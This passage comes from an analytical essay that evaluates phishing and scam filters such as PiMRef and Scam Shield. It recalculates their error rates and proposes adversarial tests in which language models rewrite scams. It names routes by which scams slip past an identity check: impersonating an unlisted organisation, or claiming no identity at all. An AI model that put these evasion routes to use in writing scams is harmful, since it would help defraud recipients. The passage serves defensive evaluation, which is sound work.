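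This is good evidence that rearranging and rewording an email does little to the check. But GPT-4o was told to preserve the one thing the check depends on, so the test did not simulate an attacker trying to defeat *PiMRef*. Other tests came closer to its weak points. When a program misspelled organisations' names, the system matched 73% to 92% of them to the right entry, depending on the type of misspelling. Some real phishing emails also escaped because their request, such as "Surprise in your inbox", contained no clear instruction.

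In a small trial on 9,369 emails from three researchers' inboxes, 90.3% of the system's flags were correct. That figure fits 93 correct flags out of 103, which would mean ten false alarms among more than 9,000 genuine emails, or about 0.1%. But 87 of the 93 phishing emails were simulations that Liu and colleagues had sent. Without the simulations, six of 16 flags would have been correct, or 38%. The participants reviewed only emails that at least one detector had flagged, so the trial could not find phishing that every detector missed.

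Most of the false alarms in the larger collection came from organisations that send mail through someone else's domain. A US tax authority newsletter arrived from govdelivery.com, and a Wall Street Journal newsletter from its parent company's dowjones.com. Ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250 false alarms, so a short list of approved addresses would remove most of them.

### Scams with nothing to check

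The check works only when an email makes a claim that the list can contradict. Liu and colleagues exclude messages such as "Hi, are you available?", which name nobody, and scams sent from an account that a criminal has taken over, where the name and the address agree. The check would also fail on wrong-number texts and on most messages in a romance scam, where the false identity is a private person. An identity check on text messages would need a different kind of list, because a text usually comes from a phone number and not a domain.

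Scammers can also invent an organisation or imitate one that is not on the list. Only 2,529 of the 8,308 phishing emails in one of the *PiMRef* test collections imitate real organisations. The system caught 2,113 of these, which is the 83.6% in the results table. If it caught none of the others, its recall on the whole collection would be 25%. Liu and colleagues discarded 5,758 of the 20,430 phishing emails they generated because the organisations did not exist, but a real scammer would have no reason to do so.

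Some of the rewritten scams from 2024 fall into this gap. An identity check could have caught the mismatched address in Chang and colleagues' original job scam, but not the internship advert that GPT-4 made from it. GPT-4's loan offer names no lender, so there is no official domain to check against. Rewording can therefore defeat the check by removing the claimed identity, though Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the email less convincing. They cite earlier work on this trade-off but did not measure it in their own emails.

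### A test for defences

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate defences across different writing models and methods of manipulation. Such tests would expose a filter that has learned only GPT-4's style, but they are not enough. Litvak's 73 emails were more damaging than most of the rewording in other studies because they satisfied the rule the filter followed. A scammer can learn such a rule by trial and error from mail that is returned or blocked, so defences should also be tested against a scammer who already knows the rule.

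The developers would first stop adjusting the filter. Someone outside the team would then receive a description of how it works and try to get scams past it. The original scams should come from sources and dates that the training data do not cover, and more than one language model should rewrite them. A separate reviewer would remove any rewrites that are no longer fraudulent, and the filter would then judge both the originals and the remaining rewrites.

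The attack would depend on the defence. Against Scam Shield, the attacker would try to make all four simple classifiers label a scam as genuine. Against *PiMRef*, the obvious attack is to impersonate a company missing from its list, or no company at all. Such a message may fool fewer people, so the test would also have to measure how recipients respond. If the developers then repair the filter, they need to test it on new attacks, because the old ones can only show that it now stops those. Litvak's revised prompt was not tested on new attacks.

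The same test has to include genuine messages on the same subjects as the scams, such as real job offers, loan letters and security notices, with some reworded in the same calm style. It also needs enough genuine messages to measure a low false alarm rate. *PiMRef* raised no false alarms on 500 reworded genuine emails, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. If one email in 100 were a scam and the filter caught 81% of the scams, a false alarm rate of 0.6% would make about four in ten of its warnings wrong. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 genuine emails without a false alarm.
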